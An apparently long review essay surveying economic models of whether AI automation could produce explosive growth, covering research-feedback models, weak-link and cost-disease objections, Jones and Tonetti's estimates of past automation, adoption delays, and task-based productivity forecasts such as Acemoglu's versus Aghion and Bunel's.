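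Automating research alone changes long-run growth surprisingly little. Suppose machines do the research, research effort rises in line with the capital stock, and production still needs workers. Trammell and Korinek calculate that technology's long-run growth rate would then rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They expect a burst of faster progress before growth settles at that rate. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips had doubled about every ten months for six years.

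The result is very different if machines do both the research and the production. Fix the human population, so that Y is proportional to A × K^a and the growth of A is proportional to A^(−β) × K^λ. Capital grows in line with output, so K is proportional to A × K^a, and therefore to A^(1/(1−a)). Putting this into the idea equation gives

growth of A proportional to A^(λ/(1−a) − β).

If the exponent is positive, every improvement in technology makes the next one come faster. Growth keeps accelerating when

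λ/(1−a) > β, or equivalently a + λ/β > 1.

Trammell and Korinek use a separate symbol for λ once machines do the research, since machines might be easier to coordinate than people.

Today a is about 0.4, and adding 1/3 gives 0.73, well short of 1. If land is the only fixed input left, a is 0.95 and the sum is 1.28. The model therefore fits the steady growth of the past century and implies acceleration after full automation, without any change in how hard ideas are to find. Output would then follow a hyperbola, like the ones fitted to the historical record, and become infinite on a fixed date. Something outside the model would stop growth before then, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes output would literally become infinite.

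Acceleration can also start very slowly. Suppose a = 1, λ = 1 and β = 3, technology initially improves by 1 percent a year, and saving, wear and output per unit of capital have the round values used above. Output growth then starts at 4.3 percent and takes about sixty years to reach 30 percent. If automation also multiplied research effort by ten at the outset, growth would exceed 10 percent immediately and reach 30 percent after about 27 years. The time until growth becomes explosive therefore depends mostly on the size of the initial jump in research and on output per unit of capital, neither of which appears in the condition for acceleration.

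### Growth rates from published models

Robin Hanson's sequence of growth eras implied a doubling time of weeks, but he got a much slower result when he modelled machine intelligence directly. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he wrote that steady growth could easily become ten or more times as fast. In the 2001 version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, which raises wages. Later they do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The model takes the rate of technological progress as given, so it includes no feedback through research. Growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson took to be 40 percent, so output would double about every two years.

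Davidson added that feedback in his 2021 report. In his account, AI would let people increase the supply of labour by investing output, as they did before richer families began having fewer children. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that he tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth. The first is the feedback through research, for which they use the same condition derived above. Using 0.32 for λ/β, they calculate that growth accelerates for any a above 0.68.

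Their next argument needs no technological progress at all. Digital workers might be so cheap that investors could multiply them quickly. In their model, labour has an exponent of 0.7 and includes both people and AI systems, and growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of a digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7).

They estimate the cost of a digital worker by dividing the computation a human brain performs, about 10^15 operations a second, by the computing speed a dollar bought in 2023. The result is about $15,000. At that cost, the economy needs to save only 20 percent of its output to grow 30 percent a year. If capital barely wears out, this means each dollar of capital produces $1.50 of output a year, about 4.5 times today's ratio. The low cost of digital workers therefore accounts for nearly all the difference between 30 percent growth and the 3 percent in the simple example.

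The cost estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth unlikely at 2023 prices if the brain performs ten times as many operations as assumed, which is within the range they cite. They add that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold error would delay explosive growth by about eight years. But the $15,000 estimate excludes robot bodies and assumes that a rush to buy chips would not raise their price. If capital wore out at 30 percent a year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

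Erdil and Besiroglu also address a subtler objection. When the human population doubles, the new people consume what they produce, but digital workers wouldn't, so each existing person would have to consume far more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply most countries' output many times over, without new inventions.

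Finally, automation could raise output so much that growth is explosive for a while even if the long-run rate never changes. Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and does them in practically unlimited quantity, while people crowd into the remaining 10 percent. For a middling assumption about how badly the human tasks hold back the whole, output rises 100-fold. Spread over 17 years, this is about 30 percent growth a year, and spread over 40 years it is 12 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this as their least robust argument, partly because the AI workforce would not be unlimited. If AI added only nine times the existing input on each task, output could rise at most tenfold. (How much the leftover tasks restrain growth is a large dispute of its own.)

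They conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is "about as likely as not" if AI automates nearly all work, but warn against high confidence because the models are being applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. Their introduction gives the same odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen, which is a bolder forecast. The conditional forecast fits their argument better because they compare the effects of automation without estimating how likely it is.

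### Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

λ/β averages 1/3 but varies widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek report that computer chips doubled in efficiency about every 18 months while the workforce in chip research grew only a fifth as fast, which implies a λ/β of about 5. For AI software, the computation needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, faster than the number of researchers grew, so λ/β is above 1. Both figures would be lower if they accounted for help from other industries. The figures matter because better chips and better software each increase the number of AI workers that a given sum can pay for.

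*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these fields in one model. Better software and better chips each speed up research on the other, and both raise output elsewhere, part of which pays for more computing. Growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Whether they do depends on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs.

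*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that having AI perform 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth, and that 8 percent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. It also estimates that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating a task in the production of final goods.

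The 13 percent threshold is surprisingly low, far below a rough estimate from the simpler model. In that model, if machines perform a fraction f of all tasks, they take over that fraction of labour's exponent in production and supply the same fraction of research effort. Growth then accelerates if f/(1−f) > (1−a)/(λ/β). With a = 0.4 and λ/β = 1/3, f has to exceed 64 percent. Most of the drop from 64 to 13 percent must come from the high returns in chips and software, so the lower figure depends on those returns lasting.

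The result also depends on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues assume that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work closely enough that the tasks left to people never choke off growth, though they consider such bottlenecks important. If the model includes bottlenecks, automating a fixed share of tasks is no longer enough, and AI has to keep taking over new tasks fast enough. They also note that growth might take many decades to become dramatic in an economy just past the threshold.

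In their most striking result, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in the other sectors make simulated output infinite within six years. The summary describes this as an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out the bottlenecks.

Much therefore depends on whether automated software research would keep accelerating itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tests this while holding computing power and the number of human researchers constant. For the acceleration to continue, AI must both perform a growing share of research tasks and produce more research per unit of computing on the tasks it already performs. Each kind of improvement needs a return above 1, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the research that this kind of improvement makes possible.

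Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52 respectively. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest unknown, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

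Tadepalli's 49 percent probability concerns AI progress alone, not explosive economic growth. A growing supply of chips, which Davidson and colleagues include, would make acceleration easier, but a shortage of computing power for training and experiments, which Tadepalli leaves out, would make it harder.

Ord questions the infinite output in such models on other grounds. Most of them assume that the speed of progress is proportional to a power of the current level of technology, A, so any growth faster than exponential must reach infinity by a fixed date. This result depends on the chosen formula, because if progress is instead proportional to A × log A, growth accelerates for ever but stays finite at every date. Reaching infinity also requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero. If training a new model always took at least three months, there could be at most four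 rounds a year, however large the gain in each. Growth could still be extremely fast, but a model that predicts infinite output in, say, six years must have stopped applying by then.

### The knife-edge objection

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that such forecasts follow trivially from an assumption about returns to scale. In the model Y = A × K^a, growth from investment alone continues forever only if a is exactly 1. If a is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually end growth, and if it is slightly higher, output accelerates toward infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge condition and distrust results that depend on one, because no measured quantity is exactly 1.

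The mathematics is right, but growth can take a long time to slow. An economy with a = 0.95, a saving rate of 0.25 and no technological progress that starts out growing by 30 percent a year would still be growing by about 20 percent a year after almost thirty years, when its capital would have grown a thousandfold. The difference between 0.95 and 1 is therefore minor for a forecast of a few decades.

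Once machines also do research, growth can accelerate without exactly constant returns. At the estimated λ/β of 1/3, it accelerates for any a above about 0.68. If land keeps a at 0.95, growth accelerates as long as λ/β is above 0.05. Hammond is right that exactly constant returns matter in the simplest model, but the main result of Trammell and Korinek and of Erdil and Besiroglu holds over a wide range of values.

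One of Hammond's better objections is that increasing returns in one place need not add up to increasing returns for a whole country. A city becomes more productive as talented people move in, while the regions they leave become less productive. This objection applies less to the λ/β of 1/3, because Bloom and colleagues estimated it from productivity in the entire US economy. It applies more to the figures for chips and software, and so to the 13 percent threshold.

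Hammond also expects the return on research to fall towards zero as AI systems that do research multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Past data can't rule this out, since the number of researchers has never grown as fast as AI could make it grow. He still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent a year.

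Competition between inventors might produce such a decline. A firm profits from an invention only until a rival improves on it, and automated research would let rivals do so sooner. Trammell and Korinek cite a model in which partly automating research lowers growth for this reason. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms at first use AI to attempt more radical inventions, but past a certain level of automation they can switch to smaller, safer ones. The growth rate of knowledge may then keep rising because inventions are more frequent, or it may rise and then fall.

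A more general reason for doubt is that adding researchers can speed up progress only so much. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps must wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard idea equation has no such limit. In that equation, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

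Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise this limit. If the tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

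Trammell thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion in technology, but there are hardly any data on how quickly the tools improve. Past growth provides little evidence, because there were usually too few researchers for the limit to matter. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when the extra agents begin to repeat each other's work.

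## Weak links and delays: why output may lag behind AI capability

Growth in these models is fastest when machines do everything, or when plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Economists who expect modest growth usually have a different case in mind, in which AI becomes extremely good at most tasks but people still have to do the rest. They accept that AI's abilities may keep rising quickly, but question how much this will raise output.

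### Cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol described the underlying problem in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes to play a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory needs far fewer workers to make a shirt. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to shirts. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects schools and hospitals.

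Economic growth also slows as spending shifts toward sectors that improve slowly, because total growth is an average of growth in each sector, weighted by how much people spend there. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose production becomes 10 percent more efficient each year, and half on care, which never becomes more efficient. Growth starts at 5 percent. As goods get cheaper, people buy more of them, but usually not enough to maintain their share of spending. Once that share has fallen to 20 percent, the economy grows by only 2 percent a year, even though the production of goods still becomes 10 percent more efficient each year.

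The weak-link idea applies the same reasoning to the tasks inside a single product. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, regardless of the quality of its other parts. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford (not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report), uses this example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He also describes a phone maker, which has to design, manufacture, market and sell its phones, and where failure at any step can waste the work done on the others. He points out that he carries 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed on its 2 percent trend.

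### How much the remaining tasks hold back output

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of a task leads firms to use only about 5 percent more of it relative to other tasks. If machines do a fraction f of tasks and people do the rest, output is

Y = [f × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

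where M is the amount of work done on each machine task and H the amount done on each human task. With σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

1/Y = f/M + (1−f)/H.

In this example, f = 0.9, M, H and Y all start at 1, and AI then increases M while H stays the same.

| Increase in machine work | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 63 |
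| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 501 |
| No limit | 10 | No limit |

Output can rise at most tenfold with an elasticity of 0.5, even if machine work becomes free and unlimited. There is no limit with an elasticity of one, because enough machine work can always make up for the missing human work.

The tenfold limit assumes that people contribute nothing after AI takes over their tasks. But if workers start out spread evenly over all tasks and the displaced ones move to the remaining tenth, each of those tasks gets ten times as many workers. If the newcomers are as productive as the people already there, H rises to 10 and the limit rises to 100-fold, which is the gain in Erdil and Besiroglu's least robust argument. That gain requires former programmers and accountants to be as good at nursing or rewiring houses as nurses and electricians are.

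The general formulas for the ceiling are

- with human work fixed: (1/(1−f))^(σ/(1−σ)),
- with displaced workers moving: (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)).

For 90 percent automation, the two ceilings are 2.7 and 27 if the elasticity σ is 0.3, and 32 and 316 if σ is 0.6. Published estimates of σ cover at least that range, so people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree a hundredfold about how much it could raise output.

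Even if output has a ceiling, it can grow very fast before reaching it. A tenfold rise requires growth of 26 percent a year if it happens over ten years, and 8 percent if it takes thirty. A hundredfold rise over the same periods requires 58 percent or 17 percent a year. Afterwards, growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in 2017. Their model takes the pace of automation as given, and the tasks not yet automated can hold growth down indefinitely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that the same model also allows explosive growth if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Aghion and his coauthors left open how fast automation has gone in the past and how tightly the remaining tasks constrain output.

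### Seventy years of automation as a guide

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, try to fill that gap with data. They use official US accounts of output, labour and capital for the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and separate figures for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. The accounts don't record which tasks machines did, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade.

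By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people were still doing. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

In their account, automation raises output with a delay. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come in later years, because the machine improves much faster than the worker. Over decades, these savings account for most of recorded TFP growth. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines improved as they did, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

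The ChatGPT estimates are the weakest part of this work, as Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical result disappears.

They use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labour, and Jones and Tonetti cite one survey of these estimates with a mean of 0.3 and newer papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers' share of national income, which rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. When something becomes much cheaper and its share of income falls,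 the elasticity is probably below one.

The size of that fall is harder to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.3. If computers did a fixed set of tasks, a thousandfold drop in the price of computing would then cut its share of income by about 99 percent, but the share fell by less than a third. Either computers kept taking over new tasks, as Jones and Tonetti's model implies, or the elasticity is closer to one than Jones and Tonetti assume. The income share alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

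Even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, unlimited output from a small sector adds little to GDP. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and an unlimited free supply of it would raise output by less than 1 percent. If all the mental work that can be done on a computer accounts for a third of GDP, making that work free and unlimited would raise output by less than 20 percent. This calculation assumes that the amount of work done on other tasks stays the same. If the half of the workforce displaced by AI moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same formula gives a gain of about 48 percent, before any new investment.

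To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback through research, with λ/β again at one third. In their forecast, better machines also take over more tasks in both research and production. They assume people get 0.5 percent better at their own tasks each year, a figure they chose by judgement.

If automation continues at its historical pace, output per person is only 3 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been with steady growth, and 13 percent higher in 2060. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The simulations also cover three long-run scenarios. If machines eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive. If people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, growth ends up at about 0.5 percent a year. In the third scenario, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so in this model no one could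 tell from GDP before the end of the century whether explosive growth was coming.

The near-term numbers have been fairly stable between drafts. The gain by 2040 was 4 percent in January, 3 percent in March and 4 percent in Charles Jones's slides from May, while the gain by 2060 went from 19 to 13 to 15 percent. The long-run forecasts are much less certain. In January's central case, growth accelerated without limit, but in March's it levelled off at 19 percent a year because a key parameter had fallen just below the threshold for runaway growth.

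Growth is much faster in a second simulation, in which Jones and Tonetti assume that machines in every sector improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, about 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent after ten years and approaches 10 percent after twenty. In the May slides, it reaches 13 percent after twenty years. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth at double its actual rate, so its calendar dates are already out of date, but the intervals are still informative. Both March simulations use the same elasticity, so weak links don't imply slow growth by themselves. The slow forecast also depends on the assumption that machines will improve and spread at roughly the pace of the past seventy years.

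Charles Jones expects the outcome to fall between the two. In the journal article based on this work, he writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links (冷眸 (2026) published a Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来*). According to an author's note, he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but finished the article before then.

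### Bottlenecks and other work

In the formula above, every task limits output if the elasticity is below one. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, drew a finer distinction in a 2025 paper, *We Won't Be Missed*. By his definition, as restated in Bara (2025), *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the quantity of that task, or the value of an extra hour of it, does too. Other tasks don't prevent the economy from growing, even if only people ever do them.

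Power generation is presumably a bottleneck, but live theatre probably isn't, since factories and laboratories could expand without more of it. Restrepo assumes that AI can do any task given enough computing power. He concludes that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, that wages approach the cost of the computing that would replace a worker, and that labour's share of income falls towards zero. People might still do many kinds of paid work, but their limited numbers would no longer hold back growth. Counting the tasks left to people is therefore not enough to predict growth.

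Bara relaxes Restrepo's assumption for physical work. Walking, seeing and handling objects, which evolution has made easy for people, are hard for machines (Moravec's paradox). If some physical bottleneck could never be automated, workers would keep a lasting share of national income.

Growth could still be fast in Bara's version because he uses an elasticity of one. In his example, mental and physical work each have a weight of one half, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Once machines do all the mental work and a fixed number of workers do the physical work, his formula gives growth of about 10 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited mental work would only double output. Even if people keep some essential physical tasks, how much growth slows also depends on the elasticity.

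### Why the past may be a poor guide

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) argues that the weak-link forecasts don't address the views of the people they are meant to persuade. He grants that Jones and Tonetti have measured past automation reasonably, but notes that a growth economist could have built the same model ten years ago. Nothing in it is specific to AI, and because the data cover several decades, what researchers have learned about AI in the past three to five years gets little weight.

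His best objection is that firms should aim their research at the tasks that hold up a whole industry, because automating those tasks is worth a great deal. The model instead assumes that new ideas improve all machines together. Targeted research would shorten the long tail of unautomated work on which the slow forecast depends. It is unclear by how much, since firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century and the historical pace already includes their efforts.

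Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. The model already lets machines replace people completely in any task they can do cheaply enough, so digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that ordinary machines can't, or if investors could multiply them faster. Two of his other changes concern research. AI ideas could feed back into AI itself, and AI might make discovery easier than the historical parameters imply. Finally, he notes that people often work with AI on a task instead of handing it over. If AI makes a nurse or an electrician more productive, the weak links get stronger. Coey acknowledges that he has not built the alternative model.

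Some of the disagreement is about when robots will be able to do general labour. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the limiting tasks. This follows from the formula, since human work sets no ceiling if f reaches one. The author expects robots to match a typical human at general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, with energy a more likely limit than labour. By the author's estimate, Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies such robots only in the 2040s or later. The evidence for the early date is thin, consisting mainly of rapid progress on mental tasks, which the author expects to carry over to physical ones, and a few demonstrations of dexterous robots.

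Potlogea and Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, accept that tasks limit one another but argue that sceptics overrate the effect. Their simulation, *GATE*, has an elasticity of about 0.6, double Jones and Tonetti's. To slow growth in the simulation, they assumed that no displaced worker moves to another task, that AI developers capture only part of the value they create, and that investors doubt whether AI will get past 30 percent of tasks. Under all three assumptions, growth still reached 12 percent a year by the time AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

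The ceiling formula helps explain how this can happen while people still do most tasks. At an elasticity of 0.6, automating 30 percent of tasks can multiply the effective supply of labour by about 2.5 if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would use up that gain in five years. At an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is only 1.7-fold and would last less than three years. So growth in the simulation stays high because AI keeps taking over more tasks and each one raises the ceiling, as in Davidson and colleagues' model with bottlenecks.

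Potlogea and Ho have shown that bottlenecks need not prevent very fast growth, but not that automation will happen quickly enough to produce it. As they acknowledge, *GATE* does not explicitly model robots, which physical tasks require, and it includes no delay while firms adopt new technology.

### Delays between capability and use

Past adoption delays have been long. Charles Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. Adoption is slow partly because jobs are bundles of tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read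 scans.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) give a reason why firms may wait to automate even when the technology improves smoothly. If the tasks in a job depend on one another, automating one may be worthwhile only if the firm automates several others too. A firm can therefore change little for years and then change a whole process at once. Until then, automating part of a job can raise the worker's income, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. If many firms made the larger change at the same time, growth could stay low for longer than AI's abilities suggest and then rise faster.

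Research has the same problem. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but Charles Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. People may also keep doing some tasks because the law requires it or customers prefer it.

### Growth above 10 percent within fifteen years

Moll and Imas use these points to make an argument about timing. They are optimistic about AI itself and believe an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. But they call growth above 10 percent in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

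They note that doubling incomes in fifteen years would require average growth of 4.7 percent a year. Because growth would have to climb from about 2 percent, the later years would need to be faster than that average. They concede that a textbook growth model with harmless-looking parameters can produce an AI growth explosion.

Their case depends on what such models take for granted. They list five assumptions, and argue that all of them have to hold:

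1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, personal services, scarce materials or anything else that still needs people.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. Technology itself advances explosively because AI automates research.

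The second assumption is Baumol's cost disease again, seen from the buyer's side. Even if AI could do 90 percent of today's tasks, its effect on growth would shrink as spending moved to the other 10 percent. The third overlaps with the objection that digital workers don't consume what they make. On the fourth, Charles Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its harms, because damage to one link can disable the whole chain.

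The five conditions aren't independent, because fast automation would also make heavy investment and automated research more likely. Some of them aren't strictly necessary either. Giving each a 60 percent chance and multiplying, as if they were independent and all required, yields only 8 percent, which makes the outcome look too improbable. Double-digit growth also doesn't require explosive technology. The tenfold rise in the earlier example, spread over ten years, means 26 percent growth a year from automation alone, without any speed-up in research.

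The first assumption may also be stricter than necessary. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's scenarios reach double-digit growth only in the extreme case. As Korinek and colleagues describe that case, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, which is far from automating the whole economy. That would still be an extraordinary change in less than four years, so the comparison supports Moll and Imas's claim about how likely such growth is more than their claim about what it logically requires.

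They say that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast, so the 4 to 5 percent figure is a judgement rather than the output of a model. They have also made a public bet that US GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Winning the bet would not confirm the 4 to 5 percent figure, because they would also win if growth reached 12 percent.

### The elasticity and the human share

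The sides could settle much of this dispute by measurement. The elasticity determines how far output can rise for a given share of human tasks, and the pace at which that share shrinks determines when. In Jones and Tonetti's accounting, as long as labour's share of income stays steady,

growth of output per worker = other sources + pace of automation / (1−σ),

where the pace is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table holds the other sources at the values that fit US growth since 1950 and shows the pace that faster growth would need.

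| Elasticity | Pace for 4.7% growth per worker | Pace for 10% growth per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3% a year | 6.8% a year |
| 0.5 | 2.8% a year | 5.3% a year |
| 0.6 | 2.6% a year | 4.6% a year |

The historical pace of automation was 1.7 percent, and the pace in the computer industry was 4.2 percent. Growth near Moll and Imas's baseline would therefore require automation to go one and a half to two times as fast as it has since 1950. Growth of 10 percent would require the entire economy to automate about three to four times as fast as it has since 1950, which is faster than the computer industry did. These figures depend on ChatGPT's estimate of past automation and on displaced workers finding equally productive work in the remaining tasks.

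The most urgent need is therefore to measure the pace of automation better. Researchers could record which tasks firms have handed over to machines, rather than which tasks AI can do in a test. Physical work deserves the closest attention, because a general-purpose robot that costs less than a worker would shrink humans' share of tasks faster than any improvement in software.

The elasticity is harder to measure because past data contain only gradual changes, whereas AI might make some tasks thousands of times cheaper. The best evidence would come from industries where AI has already sharply cut the cost of one step. If the elasticity is low, spending on that step should fall and spending on the steps around it should rise, with little change in total output. Economists could also track AI's share of national income. If it keeps rising while the price of AI work falls, either AI is taking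 over new tasks quickly or it can replace other work more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume. Either explanation would cast serious doubt on their forecast of slow growth.

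## Forecasts built up from tasks, and the data so far

Most official forecasters look about ten years ahead. They estimate which tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each, then add up the savings. Few try to measure the elasticity of substitution or the pace of automation over decades.

### The task formula

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 10 percent of a company's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The company's total costs fall by 2 percent. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the same multiplication works for a whole economy:

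TFP gain = affected tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on them.

This result, known as Hulten's theorem, means forecasters don't need to know how the tasks fit together, because spending on a task shows how much a small improvement in it is worth.

The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect costs. It also assumes small improvements, because a large one changes how much people spend on the task. The table shows the percentage gain in TFP when a task that accounts for 10 percent of all spending becomes cheaper.

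| Fall in the task's cost | Formula | Exact, σ = 0 | Exact, σ = 0.5 | Exact, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 15.2 | 25.9 |

The elasticity σ hardly matters for a 10 percent saving, but for a 90 percent saving the true gain could be from 10 to 26 percent, depending on σ. The formula is therefore reliable for AI that saves a quarter of the cost of a few tasks, but not for AI that makes a large part of all work nearly free.

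Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, which overstates large gains when the elasticity is below one. In their extreme scenario, this version of the formula gives a TFP gain of 15.5 percent by 2030, compared with 13.4 percent in their full model.

Errors also build up over long periods if forecasters keep using today's spending shares. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, calculate that the shift of spending towards slowly improving sectors cut US TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014. That is about 0.3 points a year, several times the yearly gain Acemoglu estimates from AI.

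### Two forecasts from one formula

Acemoglu splits the formula into four parts. The affected share of GDP is the share of tasks exposed to AI, multiplied by the fraction of those tasks where firms can use AI profitably. The saving is the cut in labour costs, multiplied by labour's share of the cost of these tasks.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same four parts and get a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs. These inputs all date from 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date.

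| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of these that is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **10.3** |
| **TFP gain per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | |

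Acemoglu's total is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but multiplying them makes the second total about ten times the first. Exposure accounts for nearly half of this gap and profitability for a third.

Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether language models could substantially cut the time each task takes. Aghion and Bunel take theirs from a study based on the abilities that jobs require. They acknowledge that this study doesn't measure shares of GDP, but assume the GDP share would be similar. That assumption is doubtful. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) also gives an exposure figure of about 60 percent for advanced economies, but as a share of jobs, and an exposed job can include many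 tasks that AI doesn't affect. If Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's 20 percent and kept their other inputs, their total would be 2.3 percent.

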